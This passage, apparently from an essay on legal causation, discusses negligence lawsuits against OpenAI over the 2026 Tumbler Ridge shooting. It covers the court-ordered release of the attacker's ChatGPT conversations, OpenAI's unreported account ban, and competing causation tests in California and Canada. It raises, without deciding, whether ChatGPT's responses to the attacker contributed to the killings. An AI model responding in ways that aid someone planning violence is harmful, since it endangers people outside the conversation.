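The largest group of cases concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press,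 2026) reports that the judge called ChatGPT's responses to the attacker a central issue but withheld conversations about weapons and explosives for now. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT's responses contributed to the deaths.

The Tumbler Ridge cases involve an omission as well as the chatbot's answers. OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the attacker opened another. An omission can be a component cause, like the missing handrail in Rothman and Greenland's example. But under the but-for test, the claimants would have to show that a warning would probably have led someone to prevent the shooting. Whether it would have depends on what the police, doctors and school officials already knew and would have done.

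MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for the cases to move to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about causation is there. The move could also affect which test of causation applies. Canada's Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that the but-for test is the general rule in negligence cases, with only narrow exceptions, whereas California courts instruct juries on a substantial-factor test. But an American court can sometimes apply foreign law, so keeping the cases in California would not guarantee the use of California's test.
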